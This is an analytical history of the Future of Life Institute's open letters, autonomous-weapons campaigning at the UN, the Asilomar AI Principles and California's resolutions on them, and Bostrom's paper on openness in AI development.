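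These causes were connected. The book may have helped bring people to Puerto Rico, and the conference there gave them the open letter to sign. A survey of AI researchers could show whether their opinions changed after January 2015, but it would be hard to tell from the results which cause was responsible.

There is a much stronger case that the letter influenced funding. Musk donated four days after the letter became public and gave the researchers' support as his reason, and the grants funded the kind of work the letter had asked for. He was already worried about AI and advising CSER, so he might well have given money to the cause eventually. But Open Philanthropy did not name AI risk as a priority until March 2015, and without the conference and the letter, a public grant competition open to ordinary academics would probably have come later, if at all.

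### The charge of alarmism

Press coverage was less restrained than the letter. Engadget announced that Musk was giving $10 million "to keep AI from going full Skynet", a reference to the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. Even the Oxford Martin School, where FHI was based, carried an article headed *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. CIO's *Elon Musk to fund 37 projects that aim to keep AI "beneficial"* warned that public figures such as Gates and Hawking should be careful how they described the risks. Some critics called the research agenda "anti-AI".

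Tegmark replied that the trouble with the Terminator story was that it "distracts from the real issues", not that it might come true. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark rejected the "anti-AI" label, arguing that AI researchers had a duty to make sure their work benefited people. These replies are a fair defence of the text, which is hard to read as alarmist, but a less convincing defence of the campaign. In the second paragraph of its press release on the grants, FLI mentioned that Gates, Musk and Hawking feared "potentially disastrous" consequences, and in its annual report it boasted of more than 1,000 news articles. FLI wanted the attention that famous and frightened people brought, and the headlines were a result of that attention.

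Open Philanthropy worried more specifically that attention to AI risk might lead governments to pass counterproductive regulation. It decided that grants like this one were more likely to reduce that danger than increase it.

### Later letters

FLI's later letters asked for much more. In March 2023 it called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It has about 134,000 signatures, roughly twelve times as many as the 2015 letter.

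The signatories of the 2015 letter were mostly asking for research that they or their colleagues would enjoy doing, and nobody had to give anything up. LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Sutskever, who worked at Google, could sign without any conflict with their employers. A pause, by contrast, puts the companies that observe it at a disadvantage, and a ban requires governments to make unwilling companies comply. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of AI firms, addressed the speed of development, which the 2015 letter had not.

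The 2015 letter is poor evidence of whether open letters can restrain anyone, because a single wealthy donor could grant its main request and did so in less than a week.

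## Letters and pledges on autonomous weapons

In July 2015, six months after its letter on research priorities, FLI organized another open letter, whose signatories wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons choose and attack targets without human intervention. A remotely piloted drone doesn't count if a person makes every targeting decision. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), but it needs sensors and a description of what to attack. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

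Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and campaigners want a new protocol for autonomous weapons. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

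### The campaign before FLI

Others had raised the subject years earlier. The roboticist Noel Sharkey began campaigning on it in 2007, according to the University of Sheffield's REF case study *Shaping international policy and public debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*. He argued that robots could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, as humanitarian law requires of an attacker. He co-founded a committee of concerned academics in 2009 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012. The campaign, a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch as a prominent member, grew from seven organizations to 172 by about 2020. In 2013 Article 36, a small British organization, asked states to keep "meaningful human control" over attacks, which became the central phrase of the debate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has also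 come to support a treaty.

In November 2013 the CCW parties agreed to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons. Tegmark and his colleagues founded FLI four months later, so FLI cannot have put the subject on the agenda.

### Four appeals from AI researchers

The 2015 letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). He and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, presented it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The CCW had held an expert meeting that April, and Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that he hoped the letter would "help move the UN talks along".

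In a letter on the Future of Life Institute's website, the signatories called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Their main argument was that if one major power pushed ahead, others would follow in an arms race. Because the weapons would need no rare materials, the signatories expected that factories would soon make them cheaply and in large numbers, and that terrorists and dictators would then get them too. The signatories also had a professional interest, since they did not want weapons to damage AI's reputation and cause a public backlash. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons.

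In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people among the first signatories. The signatories included 14 current or former presidents of AI and robotics societies. By January 2016 the number of researchers had reached 3,037. Hawking, Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all signed. *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (CSER, 2015) also lists CSER co-founders Tallinn and Price, but the letter clearly drew support from far beyond their circle.

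States did not respond with a ban. They held another expert meeting in 2016 and, that December, replaced the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Some states then failed to pay their dues, so the group had to cancel its first meeting, planned for August 2017.

Walsh organized the next letter, which came out that same month. In it, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, including Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, wrote directly to the CCW parties. They regretted the cancellation and asked the parties to work harder at the next meeting. The founders had only asked states to find some way of protecting people from the weapons, though newspapers reported the letter as a call for a ban. The experts met in November, as already planned.

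FLI and Russell released the short film *Slaughterbots* during that meeting, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots showed it to delegates in Geneva. In the film, a company boss demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognizes a face and fires a small explosive charge into the person's skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Russell asks viewers at the end to help prevent such a future. FLI was mainly trying to reach the public this time and did not collect signatures.

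In July 2018, FLI sought a pledge from the people who might build the weapons. More than 160 companies and organizations, including Google DeepMind, and about 2,400 individuals pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They also called on governments to pass laws against these weapons. At the CCW talks later that summer, 26 of the 88 countries present wanted a ban, according to Saint-Petersburg.ru's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов остались без поддержки в ООН*, while Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed.

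Signatories could keep the pledge without waiting for any government, which was an advantage over the letters. But FLI had no way to enforce it, and most signatories probably had no plans to make such weapons. The pledge also did not cover AI that only helps people choose targets. In 2026, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relayed a report that the US military had used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. Anthropic did not exist in 2018, but even a company that had signed could argue that its system was not an autonomous weapon as long as people approved the strikes.

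### The case against a ban

Russia has argued since at least 2018 that existing humanitarian law is enough. That law applies to autonomous weapons and obliges attackers to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. But these duties fall on people, and a commander who can't predict what a weapon will strike will struggle to judge whether using it is lawful. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, made a related point in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026): "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law." Her colleagues' concern about predictability is strongest for a weapon that roams a city for hours looking for people, and much weaker for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles.

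The United States has suggested that autonomous weapons could be more precise, as HotNews' *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat privind ”roboții ucigași* noted when covering the 2021 talks. The signatories of the 2015 letter accepted that replacing soldiers with machines could save soldiers' lives, but some feared that this would make governments readier to fight. Sharkey had argued in 2008 and 2011 that the machines were not good enough at recognizing civilians, but that was before deep learning transformed image recognition, and this kind of objection gets weaker as the technology improves.

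Hinds replied that letting an algorithm decide who lives and who dies was a "moral red line," and that better technology could not fix the problem. Much of the disagreement is over whether a ban should depend on casualty figures. Someone who cares mainly about how many civilians die should want to see the figures before banning a weapon, while someone who agrees with Hinds would ban it even if the figures were good.

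Opponents also say nobody knows where a ban should stop, because armed forces and civilians use much of the same AI. But the ICRC wants fairly specific rules that would forbid weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people directly, and restrict the others. "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems," ICRC official Cordula Droege said in The News International article *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

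The hardest objection to answer is that a country that gives up these weapons may face an enemy that has kept them. FLI replies that everyone loses if the weapons spread, and Anna Hehir, who works on military AI there, told Alabama Public Radio that some are already easy to buy or make. That availability also makes a ban harder to verify. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look the same from outside and differ only in their software. Inspectors can look for stocks of nerve gas, but a government can install new software after they have left.

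### How the consensus rule blocked a treaty

The expert group agreed on a set of guiding principles in 2019. States affirmed that international law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles are not legally binding and did not ban any weapon. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that at the CCW's review conference in December 2021, states could agree only to recognize the same principles and send the subject back to the experts. Russia did not want to limit its options, and the United States preferred a non-binding text. The ICRC (2021) called the outcome a missed opportunity, although it thought most states were ready to accept limits.

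In the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, that majority could pass non-binding resolutions. In November 2023, 164 states supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). In October 2026, 163 states voted to call for negotiations. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China was one of nine states that abstained.

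Negotiations on a protocol remained with the CCW. In late 2023 its parties asked the expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The mandate ran until 2026, and the campaign suspected that it was meant to keep the General Assembly from taking over the work. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the CCW's annual meeting in 2025 lasted only 31 minutes.

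The consensus rule gives an objector many chances, as events in 2026 show. The first came with the experts' report, which they adopted by consensus in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened provisions with wide support. They removed references to ethics, to predictability and reliability, and to the design and development of the weapons. IANS, relaying the Washington Post, reported that they had also cut a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI. The final text still called for human control and judgement. By then 70 parties to the CCW wanted negotiations, enough for a majority in a vote.

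The next chance came when the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia held up the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. Seven countries had proposed negotiations on binding rules, while the United States suggested spending five years on optional guidelines instead. Early on 21 November, the delegates compromised by giving the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) that a treaty was still possible. But the states must also agree on the instrument by consensus, so Russia can block it again in 2028.

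Russia does not bear all the blame. Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026) reports that a diplomat told reporters the day before the conference ended that only one delegation still actively opposed opening negotiations. Yet The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, citing the Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Turkey as supporters of a political document without the force of a treaty. Russia's obstruction may have spared some of these governments from having to oppose negotiations themselves.

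States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. By 2020 the campaign was looking for a government to sponsor such a treaty, and in 2021 one of its staff expected countries like Austria and New Zealand to start talks outside the UN. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November 2026 both were among the seven countries still proposing negotiations inside the CCW. No country could veto a treaty made outside it, but the leading military powers could refuse to join. The treaty might still put some pressure on them, as the one against anti-personnel mines did, though software is harder to count and destroy than mines.

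### What the AI researchers added

The earlier campaign has a much better claim to have started the CCW process. The University of Sheffield attributes the 2013 decision largely to Sharkey's campaigning and to two reports by a UN investigator, for which Sharkey supplied key evidence. Its evidence includes testimonials from the investigator, chairs of the expert meetings and the campaign's leader, a Nobel Peace Prize winner who said that Sharkey's research had inspired the campaign. Her testimonial is not very independent, because Sharkey co-founded the campaign.

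Some of Sheffield's other claims seem less well supported. It credits a 2018 report by Sharkey with getting "meaningful human control" into the draft guiding principles, but the principles that states adopted in 2019 do not contain the phrase. Birmingham City University's *Promoting Human Dignity Worldwide* also claims influence on those principles, and another REF case study claims that the lawyer Robin Geiß influenced national and international policy.

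Sheffield does not mention FLI or its letters, but this is only weak evidence against FLI's influence, since a university had no reason to share the credit. Sheffield also used the campaign's figures to count how many states raised autonomous weapons at the General Assembly each year, and these counts offer a rough test of that influence.

| Year | States raising the subject | FLI's efforts | Steps in the CCW |
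|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 16 | None, as FLI did not exist | Decision to hold expert meetings |
| 2014 | 23 | – | First expert meeting |
| 2015 | 32 | Open letter (July) | Second expert meeting |
| 2016 | 36 | – | Third expert meeting; decision to set up the formal group |
| 2017 | 34 | Asilomar principle against an arms race (January), founders' letter (August), film (November) | First meeting of the formal group |
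| 2018 | 49 | Pledge (July) | Further talks |
| 2019 | 42 | – | Guiding principles |
| 2020 | 37 | – | – |

The number rose by nine in the year of the first letter, but it had already risen by seven the year before. It fell slightly in the year of the founders' letter. The jump in 2018 came after the film and the pledge, but also after the formal group had begun to meet, which gave governments a reason to have a position. A mention shows only that a state paid attention to the subject, which it could raise to oppose a ban.

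The wording of the 2015 letter suggests that the campaigners influenced the AI researchers. The signatories asked for a ban on weapons "beyond meaningful human control", using Article 36's phrase, which the campaign had put in its own mission statement. In Britain, both groups submitted written evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee before its *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) hearing, with one submission from Article 36 and a joint one from FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project. One MP asked about "the apparent hostility to the idea of autonomous weapons systems", but the transcript does not show where he got that impression.

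The campaign already had technical expertise from Sharkey and his colleagues, but they did not run the leading AI laboratories. Some of the people who signed in 2015 did, and the signatories said that such weapons were feasible within years. Tegmark called the signatories "the AI experts who are building the technology", a remark that Stop Killer Robots reprinted. The campaign was pleased with the press coverage, which included the Guardian and the New York Times. The signatories also gave governments a selfish reason to support a ban, because even a country with little concern for foreign civilians might not want terrorists to have cheap assassination drones.

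Without FLI, the campaign could probably still have recruited some well-known AI scientists, especially as Russell already had the idea for a letter, but it would have struggled to get 1,700 of them as quickly. FLI had brought many of the field's leaders together in Puerto Rico that January and had just shown that they would sign a letter.

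## The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar on the California coast, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The participants agreed on a list of 23 principles for AI, and the following year California's legislature endorsed the list with no votes against.

### The conference and the drafting

The event ran from 3 to 8 January, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began with a two-day workshop for its grant recipients, then held the conference over two and a half days. FLI's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) contains biographies of about 150 people, nearly twice as many as went to Puerto Rico. Ten of them worked at DeepMind. Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI, and Bostrom, Yudkowsky and all three founders of CSER also attended.

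The guest list was broader than in 2015. It included Anthony Romero, who ran the American Civil Liberties Union; Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch; and Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who studied the harm existing systems might do. A few guests held official posts. Jason Matheny directed IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services; Irakli Beridze worked for the United Nations; and the economist Jeffrey Sachs advised its Secretary-General. Governance also had a clearer place on the programme. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists a talk by Bostrom on how the problems of controlling and governing AI interact, and another by the legal scholar Matt Scherer on managing the risks to the public.

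Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began work on the principles before the Asilomar conference, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and condensed it by looking for overlaps. They then surveyed the invitees, who suggested improvements and further principles, and revised the list substantially. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new version, added several principles, reworded others, and for some wrote two or more competing versions. FLI then asked all the participants whether they supported each version of each principle, and kept only those that at least 90% supported.

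If all 150 people voted, 16 objectors were enough to block a principle. When several versions competed, the one that drew the fewest objections had the best chance, and it was probably often the vaguest. The 23 principles that passed are therefore better evidence of what hardly anyone objected to than of what the participants thought most important.

### What the principles cover

The full text is in Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The principles fall into three groups:

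| Group | Numbers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Research issues | 1–5 | Beneficial AI as the goal of research; funding for work on beneficial use; exchange with policy-makers; trust and openness among researchers; race avoidance |
| Ethics and values | 6–18 | Safety; explaining failures; explaining decisions in court; designers' responsibility; alignment with human values; dignity and rights; privacy (two principles); shared benefit; shared prosperity; human control; respect for civic processes; no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
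| Longer-term issues | 19–23 | Capability caution; the importance of advanced AI; catastrophic and existential risks; recursive self-improvement; superintelligence for the common good |

The 2015 letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence. The Asilomar AI Principles, which many of the same people signed two years later, mention both superintelligence and existential risks. But most of the principles cover matters that would concern a lawyer or civil servant with no interest in superintelligence.

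**Race avoidance** (principle 5) is narrower than its title: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Two companies could race and still comply, so long as neither skimped on safety. There were also few agreed safety standards for advanced AI in 2017, so it was unclear what would count as corner-cutting. Cooperation is hard to sustain unless somebody can check compliance, because a team that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat too. The participants did not suggest who might do the checking. Principle 18, "AI Arms Race", covers only lethal autonomous weapons, and no principle addresses a race between countries to build the most capable AI in general.

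**Shared benefit** (principle 14) holds that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Read literally, this measures how many people benefit but not how much. A free app that slightly helps three billion people would rank above a drug that saves a million lives, and the principle gives no guidance on a system that helps most people but puts some of them out of work. Principle 15 adds that people should share the resulting prosperity broadly, but doesn't specify whether through taxes, wages or cheaper products. Yoshua Bengio told FLI that fairness was "very central to the safety question" because he thought people in a more equal society would be less likely to misuse AI.

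**Capability caution** (principle 19) states that, because there is no consensus on how capable AI could eventually become, people should avoid "strong assumptions" about the upper limit. This rules out planning on the assumption that AI will never reach some level, but it does not require anyone to expect that AI will get there, or to say when. A sceptic can therefore accept the principle, as the computer scientist Dan Weld did. But he told the Future of Life Institute that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He considered that concern a distraction from unemployment and from terrorists with AI.

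Roman Yampolskiy, who also signed, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that safety researchers should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for it, just as cryptographers assume the worst case by default, because they would lose nothing if they were wrong. But maximal capability is itself a strong assumption, and preparing for it has a downside if, as Weld feared, it takes attention from nearer problems. Although both men supported the same principle, they would have spent a research budget quite differently.

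**Recursive self-improvement** (principle 22) concerns the old idea of an intelligence explosion. Under this principle, systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Most of the principles use "should" and only three use "must", so this is some of the participants' firmest language. It was perhaps easier to agree on because nobody had yet built such a system. The participants did not call for a ban or define "strict". The word "designed" also leaves a gap. If engineers use one model to write much of the code for its successor, and the successor to write the next, AI is helping to improve AI even though no single system was designed to improve itself.

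### California's endorsement

On 5 April 2018, California State Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution supporting the principles. According to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), the Assembly adopted it on 25 June, and the Senate did so by 39 votes to 0 on 30 August. The resolution had 73 sponsors.

ACR 215 is a concurrent resolution, a joint statement by both chambers that the governor does not sign and that has no legal force. The operative part of the California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for developing AI and for making policy on it, and directs the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to Kiley. The proceedings were short, with hearings of 20 and 31 minutes in committee, six minutes on the Assembly floor and five in the Senate, according to CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018).

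Kiley made only modest claims for the resolution. He expected AI to disrupt nearly every area of policy, and he noted that the principles called for dialogue with legislators. "I've used this resolution as a way to begin that dialogue," he said in Nick-Kearney's *Kiley: How Should the State Handle AI Legislation?* Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reported that, after the Senate vote, he also said the resolution would help to reinforce "California's competitive edge". Competitiveness is an odd reason to support a list that includes race avoidance, and it suggests that legislators could support the principles for reasons unlike FLI's.

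FLI has a strong claim to have influenced the text of ACR 215, since the legislators reproduced all 23 principles word for word and credited the Asilomar meeting. Any effect of the resolution is much harder to find. In June 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a new resolution, ACR 96. The staff analysis for it, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), would have been a natural place to mention such an effect. The analyst called ACR 96 "virtually identical" to ACR 215 and described four AI bills then before the legislature, but did not trace any of them to the 2018 endorsement. She wrote only that using the principles in policy decisions "could help" to protect Californians, although the legislature had adopted them as guiding values five years earlier. No organization had registered support for ACR 96 or opposition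 to it.

California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, drew on a report by a working group that the governor convened. Some of the law's provisions would fit the Asilomar principles, but so would those of almost any law on AI safety.

Databases give different outcomes for ACR 96. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a collection of AI laws and policies, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, while CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists it as failed. The voting record supports CalMatters. According to Open States' *ACR 96* (2023), the Assembly adopted the resolution 74 to 0 on 14 August 2023, and the Senate sent it to its judiciary committee on 23 August. Open States lists no later action and no Senate vote, and a concurrent resolution cannot pass without one. California's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November 2024, and unfinished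 measures lapsed with it, so AGORA's entry probably records the end of the session as enactment by mistake.

It is not clear why the Senate let ACR 96 drop, but the legislature had just endorsed a different set of principles, the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) records that the Secretary of State filed the resolution backing the Blueprint on the day ACR 96 went to the judiciary committee.

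Another failed measure from 2023 shows FLI's influence more clearly. *AJR 6* (CalMatters, 2023) urged the federal government to impose the pause in training that FLI had called for in its open letter that March. The resolution cited the Asilomar principles, but some of its phrasing came from the letter, and its sponsors may well have learned of the principles there. It never got out of its first committee.

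The resolutions also overstated how distinguished the supporters were. FLI's page divides the signatories into AI and robotics researchers and "others", and anyone can add their name. LegiScan's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the text of ACR 96, calls the 3,923 others "leaders in government, industry, and academia".

### Influence on other principles

The Future of Life Institute writes in its own profile, *Asilomar AI Principles*, that the principles are widely recognized as "formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts". Two prominent lists of AI principles followed in May 2019, one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the other, the Beijing AI Principles, from a Chinese research academy and its partners. Both appeared more than two years after Asilomar, so the timing is consistent with the institute's claim but doesn't prove that Asilomar influenced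 them.

The OECD's five principles cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, robustness and accountability. The OECD wanted AI systems to be safe "throughout their entire lifecycle", which is close to the Asilomar wording, "throughout their operational lifetime". But engineers have long talked about safety over a product's life, so the similarity is only weak evidence of influence. Nothing in the five principles corresponds to the Asilomar clauses on race avoidance, capability caution or recursive self-improvement, which would have pointed to Asilomar as the source.

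The Beijing list is more similar to the Asilomar principles. It called for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" and encouraged continuing research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Few official or semi-official documents of the time mentioned either, so this overlap is better evidence of influence than overlap on safety or privacy would be. FLI had also published its principles in Chinese, which made them easy to find. But Chinese researchers could have taken the same concerns from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or many other sources.

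FLI compiled its first draft from reports that others had already written, which complicates any comparison with later lists. When a later list resembles Asilomar's on privacy or transparency, its drafters may have drawn on the same reports rather than on Asilomar.

Two surveys of AI ethics guidelines include the Asilomar principles as one document among many. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) searched worldwide and sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven themes. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and found eight themes, including privacy, accountability and fairness. Neither survey was designed to determine which documents had copied from others.

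None of the eleven themes or the eight is about superintelligence, self-improving systems or the limits of AI's capabilities. A few clauses on these subjects could fall under such broad themes, but they can't have been common. The parts of the Asilomar list that spread were therefore mostly ones that other people were also proposing, while most of the parts most distinctive of AI safety organizations did not spread. OpenAI's 2018 Charter is an exception because it includes promises on racing and shared benefit, but several of OpenAI's leaders had been at Asilomar.

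### Criticisms and replies

FLI chose who came to Asilomar, so 90% support there does not imply 90% support among AI researchers, let alone the public. Some of the voters had FLI grants. Almost everyone on the list worked in North America or Europe, and nobody worked at an institution in Africa or Latin America. Baidu was the only Chinese company represented, by its chief scientist Andrew Ng. The discussions were also hard to examine from outside. The blogger Scott Siskind, who attended, wrote in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that the conference's policy discouraged detailed reports of who had said what.

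In FLI's defence, it had invited people who were likely to disagree with it, and confidentiality lets company employees speak more freely. It also let the public sign the list afterwards. But people could only sign the whole list or decline, and those who disliked it had no way to vote against it.

A second complaint is that the principles are vague. A signatory of the 2015 weapons letter made this case in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, an essay on the website of SSEC, a University of Wisconsin research centre. He pointed to principle 17, under which powerful AI should respect the civic processes that keep society healthy. People disagree about what a healthy society is. Unless developers disclose what their systems are for and how they work, he argued, the public "has to trust technology elites" to settle such ambiguities reasonably,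 and history gives many examples of misplaced trust. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who attended, partly excused the vagueness in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*. He said the participants were trying to set standards for a field with "no cohesive identity", which is much harder than setting them for an established profession.

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) made a more general criticism in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*. They argued that people agree on principles because the principles are so general, and that disagreements begin when two of them conflict. Suppose a hospital could train a better diagnostic system on patients' records if it didn't have to ask each patient. Shared benefit (principle 14) favours going ahead and personal privacy (principle 12) favours asking, so someone who accepts both still doesn't know what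 to do. They regarded principles as a starting point, and wanted researchers to identify such tensions and work out how to resolve them. One of them, Stephen Cave, was the director of CFI and had been at Asilomar.

The principles are unenforceable, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) conceded when California endorsed them. FLI had presented them from the start as material for discussion and "aspirational goals", and by that standard they did reasonably well. Critics can also use a list of goals to hold a company to account, but only if the goals are specific enough for a failure to be visible. Requiring 90% agreement tends to remove such goals.

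FLI could name research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI among the endorsers, but they had signed as individuals and did not bind their employers. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all attended Asilomar and went on to lead OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which compete to build the most capable systems. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to remain more careful than the rival. Even so, the policy lets one developer's laxity give another a reason to relax, which the race avoidance principle was supposed to prevent.

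The companies have done more about self-improvement. In the same document, OpenAI listed it among the three kinds of capability it tracked most closely, and Google DeepMind's equivalent framework covered AI that could speed up or automate AI research. These policies resemble principle 22, though each company decides for itself which measures count as strict. Each also had its own safety researchers, who could have arrived at the idea without Asilomar. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, by July 2026 the companies were also giving their views on a pause. A pause would need the active cooperation between rivals that the participants had asked for in 2017.

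## Bostrom's paper on openness in AI development

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) warned that developers who publish everything may lose their lead over rivals just when they need it most. A developer needs a large enough lead to pause without being overtaken. FHI released the paper as a technical report, and the journal Global Policy published it in May 2017.

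OpenAI had drawn attention to the subject. When its founders announced the organization in December 2015, Altman said in an interview that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone", even though he expected it to surpass human intelligence. Bostrom knew of no academic work that directly addressed whether such openness was wise, and he called his own analysis preliminary.

By "openness" he usually meant that a developer promptly releases all its relevant code and publishes its ideas freely. But a developer can share some things and keep others secret, so he also judged each kind separately:

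| What a developer could share | Bostrom's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and scientific ideas | Good for now, possibly dangerous near advanced AI | Rivals catch up |
| Data | Much the same as code and science | Privacy is an added complication, and many data sets suit only one application |
| Safety techniques and knowledge of risks | Good, if they don't reveal too much else | Every developer can use them |
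| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Outsiders can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Developers who expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners |

### The case for openness in the short term

Bostrom asked whether openness speeds up AI development and whether faster development is good. Any number of people can use the same algorithm at once, so releasing code for free spreads existing techniques at very little cost. He thought the immediate effect would be small because the big laboratories already published so much.

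Over a longer period, openness might also weaken the incentive to invent, since a company that can't keep an idea to itself earns less from it. A law or custom that forced every developer to be open could slow research down. But inventors would still have a head start and could sell related services, and companies that let their researchers publish find it easier to hire good ones. Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger. He was more confident about a single developer choosing to be open, since other companies could still profit from their own secrets. He thought that choice would probably speed up progress, especially in theoretical work.

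He also expected faster progress to do more good than harm over this period. For example, about 1.2 million people die on the roads each year, and AI drivers might eventually save most of them. He acknowledged the dangers of autonomous weapons, surveillance and unemployment, but pointed out that industrialization had also caused great hardship at first and later made people much better off. This is an extrapolation from earlier technologies, and it could be wrong if AI displaced workers faster than they could find other jobs. Developers can withhold the code for a weapon, but they cannot easily share only harmless work, because basic AI research is useful for almost anything.

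### Why openness could become dangerous

For the long term, Bostrom considered the control problem, which is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people who control such AI to use it for the common good.

Openness might bring advanced AI sooner, but Bostrom gave this little weight because he expected it to speed up development only modestly. Whether an earlier arrival would be good depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today might want superintelligence quickly, in the hope that it would lengthen their lives. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would care more about avoiding extinction.

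Bostrom worried more about competition. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so he expected more of them to be close to the front. But this follows only if the gaps between them came from algorithms. A company that was ahead because of one secret method would lose its lead almost at once after publishing it, but one with ten times its rivals' computing power would still keep much of its lead.

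Bostrom then supposed that some safety work might be impossible until the system was nearly finished, and might take six months. A developer with a nine-month lead could do the work and still finish first, but one with a three-month lead could not. Safety measures might also permanently reduce performance, for instance if a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. These are assumptions about technology that nobody has yet built. If researchers could do all the necessary work in advance on weaker systems, and the safety measures reduced performance only slightly, even a narrow lead would be enough.

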